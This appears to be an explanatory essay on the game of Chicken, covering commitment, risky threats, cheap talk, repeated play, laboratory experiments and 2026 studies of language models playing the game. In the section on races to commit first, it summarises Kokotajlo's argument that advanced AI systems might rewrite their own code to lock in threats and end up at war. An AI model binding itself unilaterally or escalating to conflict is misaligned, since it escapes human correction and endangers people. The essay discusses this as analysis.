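Suppose A chooses first, and B sees the choice before responding. We can solve this game backwards, starting with B, who will insist if A has yielded and yield if A has insisted. A can work this out in advance, so A chooses between getting 3 by yielding and 9 by insisting. A therefore insists and gets 9, while B gets 3.

B would be better off if A knew that B could not see A's move. The two players would then be back in the simultaneous game, where each averages 5.4 in the mixed equilibrium.

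The order of moves makes no difference in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because insisting is dominant for both players. In Hero, the first mover gets the highest payoff by yielding, because the other player then insists.

B might try to reverse the result by announcing beforehand that B will insist whatever A does. If A believes this, A yields and B gets 9. These two plans form a Nash equilibrium, since neither driver gains by changing plan alone. But if A insists anyway, carrying out the threat lowers B's payoff by 3, so solving the game backwards rules the threat out. Philosophers have disagreed about whether the threat should be ruled out. David Gauthier argued in the 1980s that if it is rational to adopt a threat, it is also rational to carry it out when it fails. Gregory Kavka thought that a person can have good reason to intend an act without having good reason to perform it.

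### Giving up the option to yield

A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window, in full view of the other driver, can no longer swerve and so does not need to make a threat to go straight believable. The other driver has to swerve to avoid a crash. Losing the option to swerve raises the first driver's payoff to 9, whereas losing an option could never benefit someone making a decision alone.

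In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Schelling (1980) works out the logic for bargaining. He imagines a culture in which the words "cross my heart" make an offer absolutely binding. If a buyer and a seller know each other's limits, each tries to be first to make a firm offer. Once one of them does, the other must accept it or lose the deal, and so accepts.

Changing one's own payoffs can work as well as removing an option. In a footnote, Schelling suggests that the right of way on the road might go to the first driver who is fully and visibly insured. Suppose an insurer promises A enough to raise A's crash payoff from 0 to 4. A now prefers a crash to yielding alone and insists whatever B does. B yields, A gets 9, and the insurer pays nothing. B cannot do the same, because no company would insure a second driver against a collision with the first.

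Negotiators do something similar when they raise their own side's expectations. Union officials who want $2 and expect an offer of $1.60 may persuade their members that anything much below $2 would prove the officials incompetent. They can then truthfully tell management that they would lose their positions if they settled for less. Schelling admits that it is hard for an outsider to know whether officials do this by calculation or by instinct.

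### How commitments fail

A commitment has to be irreversible. Suppose A bets a friend 4 that A will not yield. Yielding would then leave A with 3 or −1, so A insists. But because the friend now expects to win nothing, B can pay the friend a small sum to call off the bet. Schelling notes that this is harder if A bets with many people or with someone hard to reach. An opponent can also persuade a committed player to concede by showing that the concession is consistent with the player's position. This may suit a player who wants to give way and needs an excuse.

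The other side also has to see the commitment. In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy the world if the country is attacked, but it delays the announcement for a few days, and the attack comes first. A driver who throws away the steering wheel unseen is committed to insisting but has not influenced the other driver. For the same reason, a driver who visibly cannot receive messages has an advantage, because the other driver cannot deter them by committing first.

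Timing is the hardest condition to meet. In a variant of the "cross my heart" story, the parties bargain by letter, and an offer binds its sender as soon as they sign it, but the other party learns of it only when the letter arrives. If two letters cross in the post, both parties can end up bound to incompatible positions.

We can treat the decision to commit as a game of its own. Each driver secretly decides whether to discard the wheel or keep it. If only one discards it, the other sees this and yields. If both keep their wheels, they play the mixed equilibrium of the ordinary game, with an average payoff of 5.4.

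| | B keeps the wheel | B discards the wheel |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the wheel** | 5.4, 5.4 | 3, 9 |
| **A discards the wheel** | 9, 3 | 0, 0 |

This is Chicken again, with R lowered from 7 to 5.4. In the mixed equilibrium, each driver discards the wheel with probability 6/11 and gets an average payoff of about 4.1. The drivers crash 33% of the time, including crashes where both kept their wheels, up from 16% when neither could commit. A driver benefits from being the only one able to commit, but letting both commit can leave both worse off.

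Often only one side can commit itself. Schelling points out that a democratic government and a totalitarian one may differ in how far they can tie themselves to public opinion. A government can also hold firm more easily when its legislature has fixed the government's position and adjourned than when the government is free to negotiate.

### Threats that carry only a risk

A threat to crash for certain is hard to believe when carrying it out would be suicidal. Schelling observes in *The Art of Commitment* that nobody thought Churchill had to recalculate whether to fight on the beaches, whereas declaring war over Poland was a deliberate choice. Many territories are not worth a war, so a government defending one needs some other way to make its threat believable.

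One way is to threaten a risk. Suppose B is set on insisting and A would otherwise yield, which gives B 9 and A 3. A wants both to yield, and threatens to do something that will cause a crash with probability p if B refuses. If the crash does not happen, B still gets 9. Refusing is then worth 9(1 − p) to B, and accepting is worth 7, so B accepts if p is above 2/9. In general, the risk has to exceed

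(T − R)/(T − P).

A player who demands more must threaten a larger risk. To make B yield while A insists, A would have to threaten a risk above 2/3, because B would get only 3 by accepting.

The smaller risk also reduces A's expected loss from carrying out the threat. A gains 4 if B accepts. If B refuses, A would lose 3 from a certain crash, but loses only 2/3 on average from a 2/9 chance of one. The threat is therefore worth making if A thinks the chance that B will accept is more than 1 in 7, compared with 3 in 7 for a threat of certain disaster.

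If A knows how B ranks the outcomes, there need be no danger, because A can make the threat only if it will work and otherwise yield. The danger comes from not knowing B's ranking. Suppose there is a 10% chance that B would never give in. Threatening a 2/9 risk of a crash is still worthwhile for A, and the overall chance of a crash is 2.2%. That chance grows with the likelihood of a stubborn opponent, up to 19%, beyond which A does better to yield.

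In Robert Powell's models of nuclear crises, both sides have such doubts, and each can back down or push on at a growing risk of disaster. A state's resolve is the greatest risk of disaster it would accept to prevail rather than back down, which equals (T − S)/(T − P). Resolve is 2/3 for both drivers in the running example, but only 1/6 for a driver whose crash payoff is −27.

When each state knows the other's resolve, the less resolute one backs down at once, but when they are uncertain, each may push on in the hope that the other will stop first. The more resolute state may then overestimate its opponent's resolve and back down first. The crisis can also end in nuclear war, even though both states would rather back down than fight one.

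Suppose that, in a simplified contest, each side privately sets the highest total risk it will run, and the danger rises until it reaches the lower limit. The side with the lower limit then gives in, so its limit determines the risk both sides run. If the limits are 10% and 30%, the second side wins after both have run a 10% risk. If the first side raises its limit to 20%, it still loses, and the risk doubles. A government that resolves to stand firm for longer may therefore increase the danger without changing who wins.

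All of this assumes that leaders can choose the size of the risk, but the shooting down of the U-2 over Cuba suggests that they often cannot. A government that means to run a risk of 2/9 might be running a risk of 1/2, and its opponent would have no better idea of the true figure.

### Talk without commitment

Most announcements do not bind the sender. Economists call a message cheap talk if sending it has no direct effect on payoffs and leaves the sender free to do something else. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) use two tests for whether a listener should believe a message about the sender's plans. A message is self-committing if the sender would want to carry out the stated plan once the listener believed it. It is self-signalling if the sender wants the listener to believe it only when it is true.

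In Chicken, "I will insist" passes the first test, because the other driver would yield if they believed it. It fails the second, because a driver who secretly plans to yield also wants the other to believe it. R is greater than S, so being believed raises that driver's payoff from 3 to 7. In Leader, S is greater than R, so a driver who plans to wait wants the other to go and has no reason to bluff.

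This difference limits what we can learn about Chicken from the best-known work on talk. Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, considers firms that might enter a market with room for only one. He shows that talk can bring partial coordination, but never complete coordination if the firms' interests conflict even slightly. Rasmusen (2001) points out in *Notes on Item 30* that the model assumes a firm outside the market does better when its rival enters than when neither does, which makes the game Leader.

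In the model described by Crawford (1998) in *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk*, the players announce their plans at the same time, in one or more rounds. They carry out the first pair of announcements that forms a pure equilibrium. If no such pair comes up, they play the mixed equilibrium.

In a Leader game with payoffs of 9, 7, 3 and 0, players who cannot talk average 4.85 and reach a pure equilibrium half the time. With one round of talk, they average about 6.3 and reach a pure equilibrium 72% of the time. Further rounds bring the average close to 7, still below the 8 they would get if talk always led to a pure equilibrium.

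The same procedure achieves nothing in Chicken. If the other driver announces "insist", a driver gets 3 by answering "yield" but an average of 5.4 by answering "insist", which leads to the mixed equilibrium. If the other driver announces "yield", answering "insist" gives 9. Both drivers therefore always announce "insist" and ignore the other's announcement.

The main experiments also used a game in which the players want to avoid a dispute. In Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1989), in *Communication in the Battle of the Sexes Game*, people could announce their plans before playing Battle of the Sexes. Crawford gives these rates of coordination, some of which also draw on two later papers by the same group:

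| Who could send messages | Pairs that coordinated |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 41% |
| Both players, one round | 55% |
| Both players, three rounds | 63% |
| One player only | 95% |

When only one player could speak, the pair almost always reached that player's favourite equilibrium. Speaking alone was nearly as good as moving first. When both players spoke, their announcements often clashed. Farrell and Rabin add that many players in this experiment announced plans that passed neither test, apparently hoping for an attractive result that was not an equilibrium.

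Talk improved coordination much less in Chicken itself. In *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?*, Duffy and Feltovich (2000) had people play ten rounds against changing opponents, with payoffs of 80, 70, 50 and 40. When one randomly chosen member of each pair could announce a plan, coordination rose only from 47.5% to 53.2%. Senders who said they would insist did so 43% of the time, and 70% of the people who received that message insisted anyway. Ignoring the message was reasonable, because insisting against these senders earned slightly more on average than yielding.

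*Cheap talk in the game of chicken*, a master's thesis at Massey University, tested 180 people and found that neither one-way nor two-way messages made equilibrium outcomes significantly more common. Senders used one-way messages to take charge, while two-way messages made people more cooperative. Together with the theory, these results suggest that the 95% figure would not carry over to Chicken.

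### Moves and countermoves

Drivers can also react to each other's moves. Rapoport and Guyer allowed for this in part of their taxonomy. *Integrating Strategic Properties with Social Perspectives* explains that they asked whether a dissatisfied player could force the other to switch by switching first, but looked only one move ahead. Steven Brams's "theory of moves" covers longer sequences. Play starts in one of the four cells, and either player may switch strategy. The players then alternate until one of them chooses to stay or play returns to the starting cell. They receive only the payoffs in the final cell.

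Suppose both drivers are yielding, and A considers insisting. The play would continue as follows:

1. A insists, which would give A 9 and B 3 if play stopped there.
2. B insists too, expecting A to back down.
3. A yields, because 3 is better than 0.
4. B stays put with 9.

A foresees that insisting will end with a payoff of 3, so A keeps yielding. B reasons the same way, so mutual yielding is stable under these rules, although it is not a Nash equilibrium. If play starts with both insisting, each wants the other to back down first, because the first to back down gets 3 and the other gets 9.

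If only A is insisting at the start, A would like to stay there, but B can gain by insisting too and forcing A to yield. In Brams's theory, A can anticipate this and move to mutual yielding first. This concession may look generous, but it can be in A's own interest because it gives A 7 rather than 3.

The weak point is the second step, in which B enters the "crash" cell and A then leaves it, because drivers cannot undo a crash. The rule makes more sense for a dispute such as a price war, where both sides can survive a short period in which neither yields, although the losses during that period would still count.

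The results also depend on where play has to stop. If each driver could move only once, B would have to choose between yielding, with a payoff of 3, and a final crash, with a payoff of 0. B would yield, so A would gain by insisting, and mutual yielding would no longer be stable. The payoffs also don't specify in which cell play starts or who may move first. An analyst applying the theory to a real crisis has to supply these facts, and they can determine the result.

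### Races to commit first

If committing first is an advantage, each player has reason to commit sooner. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, examines where this could lead agents that choose only by expected consequences and ignore how a situation came about. Kokotajlo calls such agents both bullies and cowards, because they exploit anyone who will give in, and they give in to anyone who has already committed.

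An agent that works out another's commitment before settling its own plan is in the position of the second driver, even if the other agent has not acted yet. This gives agents a motive to commit before they have thought much about each other.

Suppose the drivers in the steering-wheel game get a second, earlier chance to discard their wheels. If neither takes it, they go on to the game with one chance, which is worth about 4.1 to each, so keeping the wheel is less attractive than before. The average payoff in the mixed equilibrium falls to about 3.4. As the number of earlier chances grows, it approaches 3, the payoff from simply yielding, and the drivers crash almost half the time.

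Kokotajlo worries about advanced AI systems, which might bind themselves by altering their own code. In one of his examples, two systems each commit early to punishing anyone who bullies them, but they use different formulas for a fair division. When they meet many years later, a demand that seems reasonable to one counts as bullying to the other, and they go to war.

One objection is that systems intelligent enough to make such commitments would see the danger. Kokotajlo replies that they would have to see it before committing, and that systems gain an advantage in the race by committing before they have thought it through. He also explains why people rarely make ruinous threats: they find it hard to bind themselves for life, and they usually have reputations to protect. AI systems may face neither constraint. He is not certain that the problem is large. His argument is strongest for agents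 that can predict one another well and cannot take a commitment back.

Some decision theorists favour "updateless" agents, which follow the plan they would have chosen before learning anything about their situation. An updateless driver might go straight even after seeing the other driver throw their steering wheel out of the window, if a policy of doing so would have deterred the other from throwing it. Committing first against such a driver then brings no reward. But adopting the policy amounts to making many commitments at once, and two drivers who adopt incompatible policies will still crash.

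A more promising remedy is to make commitments conditional on each other. Suppose each driver can read the other's commitment, and both commit to yielding if the other has made the same commitment and insisting otherwise. Both then yield and get 7. A driver who commits to anything else faces an opponent who insists and gets at most 3, so neither gains by deviating. But two drivers who word the rule slightly differently would fail to recognise their commitments as the same, so both would insist and crash.

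A milder rule reduces this danger. The driver insists only a quarter of the time against anyone who has not made the same commitment. This is just above the 2/9 risk needed to deter an insister, who would average 6.75 instead of 7. Two drivers who failed to recognise each other's commitments would crash only once in sixteen meetings and average about 6.2.

This works only if the drivers agree on what to do when their commitments match. If one proposes mutual yielding and the other proposes taking turns at insisting, they are in dispute again. Another proposal is a compulsory delay before commitments become binding, so that each side can see the other's and withdraw its own. Neither side would then be bound before seeing the other's commitment, but the two might compete to be the last to withdraw.

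*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) originally argued that an agent could escape a commitment race by refusing to simulate its opponent until it had committed. Its author later found a potentially fatal flaw in this argument and then made only a narrower claim. If both sides race and their commitments overlap a little, the proposed solution can keep the overlap from escalating to disaster.

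## Repeated play

Two drivers who expect to meet again can influence each other without throwing away a steering wheel, because each can reward or punish the other's behaviour in later rounds. Suppose A and B play the running example repeatedly and after each round there is a probability δ of another, so the game lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average. Game theorists call δ the discount factor. Roemheld (2013), in *Evolutionary Extortion and Mischief*, also uses it to represent impatience, since a payoff that matters less because it comes later is like one that may never come.

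### What patient players can sustain

A player who always yields gets at least 3 in every round. An opponent who always insists can limit the player to 3, because yielding is the best response to insisting. Therefore, 3 is the most that either player can guarantee.

The folk theorem implies that sufficiently patient players can sustain any pair of average payoffs that some mixture of the four outcomes produces, as long as both players get more than 3. For example, the players could both yield in half the rounds and let A insist alone in the other half, which gives averages of 8 for A and 5 for B.

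Roemheld's version of the theorem uses the threat of returning to an equilibrium of the single game that both players like less than what they agreed on. In Chicken, that has to be the mixed equilibrium, so this threat supports only averages above 5.4. To support averages down to 3, the players have to threaten to switch to the equilibrium in which whoever breaks the agreement yields.

Suppose they agree that both will yield in every round. By breaking the agreement, A gets 9 instead of 7 once. If A must then yield for good while B insists, A gets 3 in every later round. Keeping the agreement is at least as good if

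7 ≥ 9(1 − δ) + 3δ,

which means that δ must be at least 1/3. In general, the threshold is (T − R)/(T − S). A game with an expected length of one and a half rounds is long enough, and no harsher threat could lower the threshold, because nobody can hold a player below 3.

If both players instead revert to the mixed equilibrium after a breach, A gets 5.4 in later rounds, and δ must be at least 5/9. Milder punishments are possible too.

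| What happens after A insists | Lowest δ that deters A | B's payoff during the punishment |
|---|---|---|
| A yields and B insists for good | 1/3 | 9 |
| A yields and B insists once, then both yield again | 1/2 | 9, for one round |
| They take turns at insisting, starting with B | 1/2 | 9 and 3 alternately |
| Both play the mixed equilibrium | 5/9 | 5.4 on average |

A worse crash does not make mutual yielding easier to sustain. The first three thresholds don't depend on P, because the players don't expect to crash under those punishments. The fourth threshold rises as the crash gets worse. With a crash payoff of −27, the mixed equilibrium gives each player 6.75, which is a weak punishment, so δ must be at least 8/9.

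Chicken also differs from the Prisoner's Dilemma when the players know which round is the last. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both insist in the last round whatever has happened, so neither can use it to threaten the other in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. In Chicken, the players can choose the last round's equilibrium based on earlier behaviour. Suppose there are two equally weighted rounds. If both yield in the first, they play the mixed equilibrium in the second, and if only one insists, that player must yield in the second. Keeping to this plan gives 7 + 5.4 = 12.4 and insisting in the first round gives 9 + 3 = 12, so both yield in the first round, though they cannot agree to yield in the second as well.

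### Punishments that benefit the punisher

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the usual threat is the "grim trigger", in which a player yields until the other insists, then insists for ever. With the running example's S and P exchanged, it works if δ is at least 1/3, the same threshold as in Chicken, because the offender ends up with 3 per round in both games. The punisher, however, ends up with only 3 per round in the Prisoner's Dilemma, compared with 9 in Chicken.

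The threat is easy to believe because B gains from carrying it out and has no reason to forgive A. But this also gives B a reason to want a breach. When A insists, B loses 4 in that round and gains 2 in every later one, so B benefits overall if δ is above 2/3. At δ = 0.9, B's net gain is 14. B would gain even more by falsely claiming a breach, because B would avoid the initial loss.

If both players see every move perfectly, B gains nothing from a false claim. Outside the laboratory, people can disagree about what counts as insisting. Two neighbouring states may each believe that the other insisted first, and if each then insists and expects the other to yield as punishment, they crash.

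A punishment of one round reduces the temptation to make a false claim. The victim of a real breach then never fully recovers the 4, and a false claim gains only 2. Reverting to the mixed equilibrium removes the temptation entirely because it lowers the punisher's payoff by 1.6 a round. For the same reason, both players would rather forget the breach, which makes the threat less believable. I don't see a punishment in Chicken that avoids both problems and also works for very impatient players.

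### What one player can enforce alone

So far both players have had to follow the same plan, but one player can adopt tit-for-tat without any agreement. That player yields in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move in each later round.

In the running example, a player who insists alone scores 6 more than the other in that round. A tit-for-tat player yields in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move, so after any number of rounds it has insisted either as many times as the opponent or one time fewer. Its total payoff is therefore either equal to the opponent's or 6 lower, and the difference between their average payoffs per round approaches zero as the game gets longer.

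Dimou and McAvoy (2025), in *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games*, prove that a player can enforce a symmetric relationship, such as equal payoffs, either in games of every length or only in games that go on forever. Chicken belongs to the second group because no choice in a single round guarantees equal payoffs. They also show that if a player can enforce some relationship between expected payoffs, the player can do it with a strategy that depends only on the previous round.

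Equal payoffs may still be low. Against an opponent who always insists, a tit-for-tat player crashes in every round after the first and averages close to 0, while always yielding would earn 3 per round. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, insisting is the best response to such an opponent, so tit-for-tat loses almost nothing.

Other strategies of this family, which William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered, enforce an unequal split. An opponent who tries to earn more gives most of the gain to the enforcer. Roemheld finds that the victim can extort the enforcer in turn in games where the payoff a player can secure exceeds the lowest payoff that both can get together. The running example meets this condition, since the two payoffs are 3 and 0. As elsewhere in Chicken, a player who is willing to crash for a while can put pressure on anyone who would rather take the 3.

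### Taking turns

Players can share equally by taking turns insisting, which gives each an average payoff of (T + S)/2. This is better than mutual yielding if T + S exceeds 2R. In the running example, taking turns averages only 6, but if T rises to 12, the average rises to 7.5 and taking turns becomes better than mutual yielding.

However, the player who yields first has to wait for the 12. That player prefers taking turns to mutual yielding only if 3 + 12δ ≥ 7 + 7δ, so δ must be at least 4/5.

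Taking turns also requires no threats, whatever the total payoff, because the players are at one of the two pure equilibria in every round and neither can gain by breaking the pattern. It therefore works even when the players are too impatient to sustain mutual yielding or know which round will be the last. The two drivers in the running example might sensibly settle for 6 each if they doubt that threats would keep them both yielding.

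Players who take turns must still settle who goes first. If they have no visible roles, they cannot assign the first turn, for the same reason that they cannot reach a pure equilibrium in a single game. *Turn-Taking in Finitely Repeated Symmetric Games* (Sibly, Tisdell and Evans, 2015) describes V. Bhaskar's solution, the egalitarian convention, in which both players choose at random until their choices differ and then alternate. Lau and Mui extended it to games without a fixed end and showed that the expected wait before alternation begins grows with the degree of conflict, measured by the ratio of the two players' payoffs in a pure equilibrium.

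Suppose that, in the version with T at 12, whoever yields in the first round where the choices differ gets to insist in the next. Very patient players then insist about 41% of the time until they start alternating, which takes about two rounds on average. They insist less often than in the mixed equilibrium of a single round, where the rate is 62.5%, because yielding now earns them the next turn.

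With T back at 9, patient players have no reason to try to alternate, because they already get more when both yield than they would by alternating.

Sibly and colleagues tested turn-taking in the laboratory, though not in Chicken. In their "allocation game", two players who choose differently divide an amount unequally, two who both insist get a little each, and two who both yield get nothing. This gives the ordering T > S > P > R, which is Hero with the strategy names exchanged. They also used two games in which the payoff from mutual insistence is high enough to make insisting dominant, but taking turns still gives the largest total. Because players knew how long each game would last, they should never have taken turns in these two games if they were purely self-interested and expected the same of each other.

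Turn-taking nevertheless emerged in all three games, with and without communication, and about as often where insisting was the dominant strategy as in the allocation game. Sibly and colleagues attribute this to a mix of players, some of whom like to cooperate, some of whom hate to be behind, and some of whom care only about their own money but imitate the cooperators until the last round. Turn-taking was slightly less common when the conflict of interest was sharper, but the difference was not statistically significant. When people could talk, they cooperated more, and competitive behaviour disappeared from the games with a dominant strategy.

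Kuzmics and colleagues found even more turn-taking in an earlier experiment, where 93% of observations in a two-person allocation game ended in it. I expect a lower rate in Chicken because alternating is the only good way to share equally in an allocation game, while Chicken players can also do so by both yielding, as the better-informed pairs studied by Friedman, Rabanal and colleagues often did.

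### Experiments on repeated Chicken

In the classic test of whether a worse crash makes people more careful, Rapoport and Chammah (1966) varied the penalty for both players insisting across versions of the game. People insisted less when the penalty was heavier.

The mixed equilibrium predicts this direction of change, but this is weak support for the theory because ordinary caution would produce the same change. Making the crash worse in a symmetric game changes both players' payoffs, so the result cannot show whether players respond to their own payoffs, as cautious people would, or to the other player's, as in the mixed equilibrium. Repetition complicates the test further, because a fixed pair can learn to yield to each other, or to take turns, while remaining far from the mixed equilibrium.

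Kümmerli and colleagues (2007), in *Human cooperation in social dilemmas*, compared repeated Snowdrift with the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and found consistently more cooperation in Snowdrift. The strategies that do well in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a forgiving form of tit-for-tat and "Pavlov", also did well in Snowdrift. Pavlov repeats a choice after a good result and changes it after a bad one. Women cooperated more than men in the Prisoner's Dilemma but not in Snowdrift.

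Some of the cooperation in Snowdrift may be a best response to someone who refuses to help. Cooperating is never a best response in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so repetition need not be the cause of the higher cooperation in Snowdrift.

Many conflicts that people call Chicken are between groups, such as states, or unions and employers. Bornstein, Budescu and Zamir (1996) designed a game to model such conflicts in *Cooperation in Intergroup, N-Person and Two-Person Games of Chicken*. It has two teams of two, and each player plays Chicken against the other team and against their own teammate at the same time. If neither team yields, the result is disastrous for both, as in a war or a strike.

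They compared this game with ordinary two-person Chicken and with a version for a single group of four. Players played all three games repeatedly and could signal before each round whether they intended to cooperate. They were considerably less cooperative in the team game than in the other two.

The comparison with the group of four is informative because four people have to coordinate in both games. Bornstein and colleagues judge the coordination problem to be equally large in each, so they attribute most of the extra competitiveness to the structure of the conflict rather than to the number of players. Each player has a teammate who might make the concession instead. If this carries over to real disputes, results from pairs of individuals make conflicts between groups look easier to settle than they are.

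### Language models playing Chicken

Several studies from 2026 had language models play Chicken, usually against other models. Most models yielded most of the time.

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games, including repeated Chicken and a version with a lower payoff for crashing. The models saw the full history of play, with neutral letters in place of the words "swerve" and "straight". Twenty of the 25 models chose the risky option in less than 9% of rounds across the Chicken games. Playing so cautiously earns less than taking the risk when the opponent nearly always yields. These percentages combine the two versions, so they don't show whether models took the risk less often when the payoff for crashing was lower.

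*GT-HarmBench* has 379 high-stakes Chicken scenarios, each played for a single round. On average, models chose an action that gave the highest total payoff 77% of the time, with results ranging from 36% for the small model Qwen3 8B to 92% for Claude 4.5 Opus. In many of the scenarios, one-sided yielding gives the same total as mutual yielding, so a model can score well there just by avoiding the crash, and the figures are therefore not rates of yielding. Because all the scenarios have high stakes, they do not show what happens when the stakes rise.

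*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) used payoffs of 1, 0, −1 and −10, for which players in the mixed equilibrium yield 90% of the time. The models mostly yielded at close to that rate, but a general preference for the safe option would produce much the same result.

The models mostly yielded even more when they received signals that their opponent was similar to them. The paper has a theory for this, in which a player assigns a probability b to the other player having the same chance of insisting as they do, whatever chance they choose. With these payoffs, the equilibrium chance of insisting is (1 − b)/(10(1 + b)), which falls from 10% when b is 0 to about 3% when b is one-half and 0% when b is 1.

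Averages hide large differences between models. In *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026) matched ten open-weight models against each other in single rounds, with 300 runs per pairing. The 8-billion-parameter version of IBM's Granite 4.1 insisted in 96% of rounds, while the 3-billion and 30-billion versions never did. A model's family and size are therefore poor guides to how it will play.

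On a scale from 0 to 100, the two Granite models that always yielded had the highest average scores of the ten models, 87.5 and 87.3. The model that nearly always insisted had the lowest, 69.6. Its opponents must have insisted more often than in the mixed equilibrium, since otherwise insisting would have scored at least as well as yielding. In a pool of models that yielded more often, the same strategy could have scored highest.
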